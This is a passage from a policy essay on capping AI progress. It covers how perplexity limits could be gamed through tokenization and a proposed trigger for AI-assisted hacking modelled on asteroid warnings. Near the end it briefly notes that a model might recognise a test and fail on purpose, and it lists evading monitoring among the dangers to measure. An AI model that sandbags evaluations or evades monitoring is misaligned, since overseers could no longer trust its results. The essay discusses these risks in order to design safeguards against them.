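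In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from given, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could change a model's perplexity without changing what the model can do. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and each developer divides text differently. Suppose two models give the word "asteroid" a probability of 1/16. One treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. A company close to the limit could use longer tokens to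 make its model appear less capable. It could also leave the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and train the model on it later.

An outside body could prevent some of this by measuring loss per letter on its own secret texts. Each company now tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. No such fix exists for reinforcement learning. Kaplan also objects that a cap would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measure the dangers more directly, but they are harder to define and more open to dispute.

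The proposal also lacks most of what made the ozone limits work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the OpenAI post, calls it a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies keep publishing their figures, because the ozone treaty also began with an agreement to exchange data. But governments added numerical limits and deadlines to that agreement only two years later, and AI is changing faster than the ozone problem did.

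### A trigger modelled on asteroid warnings

Governments could start with a trigger for a warning, which demands less of companies than a limit. The asteroid agencies chose a quantity that they could calculate, a level, a body to respond and an action, and published all of them before they had an asteroid to argue about. A trigger for AI-assisted hacking could follow the same plan:

| | Asteroid warning | AI trigger |
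|---|---|---|
| Measure | Chance of impact by an object wider than 10 metres | Successes in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network |
| Level | Over 1% | Two successes in 50 attempts |
| Responder | IAWN | The head of Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Required action | Notify the UN and the space agencies | Warn financial regulators within two days; they order urgent repairs within a week |

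The number of attempts matters as much as the level. If a model can complete the attack 10% of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

so a test with ten attempts would miss more than a third of such models. With 50 attempts and a threshold of two successes, the test would catch about 97% of them. It would also raise an alarm for about 9% of models whose real success rate is only 1%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the model tries its best.

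Claude Mythos Preview would have met the condition, since it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Japan's regulator issued its instructions to banks 45 days after Anthropic announced the model. A trigger agreed beforehand could have saved most of that time, because officials would already have decided what to do. A false alarm would waste less than the 1976 vaccinations did, because the repairs would be useful anyway.

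Unlike an asteroid, an AI model might evade detection. A company might withhold it from testing or train it to do badly on this particular attack, and the model itself might recognise the test and fail on purpose. The institute would therefore need legal access to models before release and several secret versions of the test. It could still publish the level, so that outsiders could see whether officials had quietly raised it.

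The responder might also decline to act, as SMPAG's members did when 2024 YR4 probably met their condition for planning a space mission. They had good reasons, and a trigger that nobody can override would be dangerous when the measure is wrong. A sensible compromise is to let the responsible official refuse only if they publish their reasons within the same two days. The official would also have to raise the level or change the test every year or so, because once freely available models can complete the attack, another success gives no new information.
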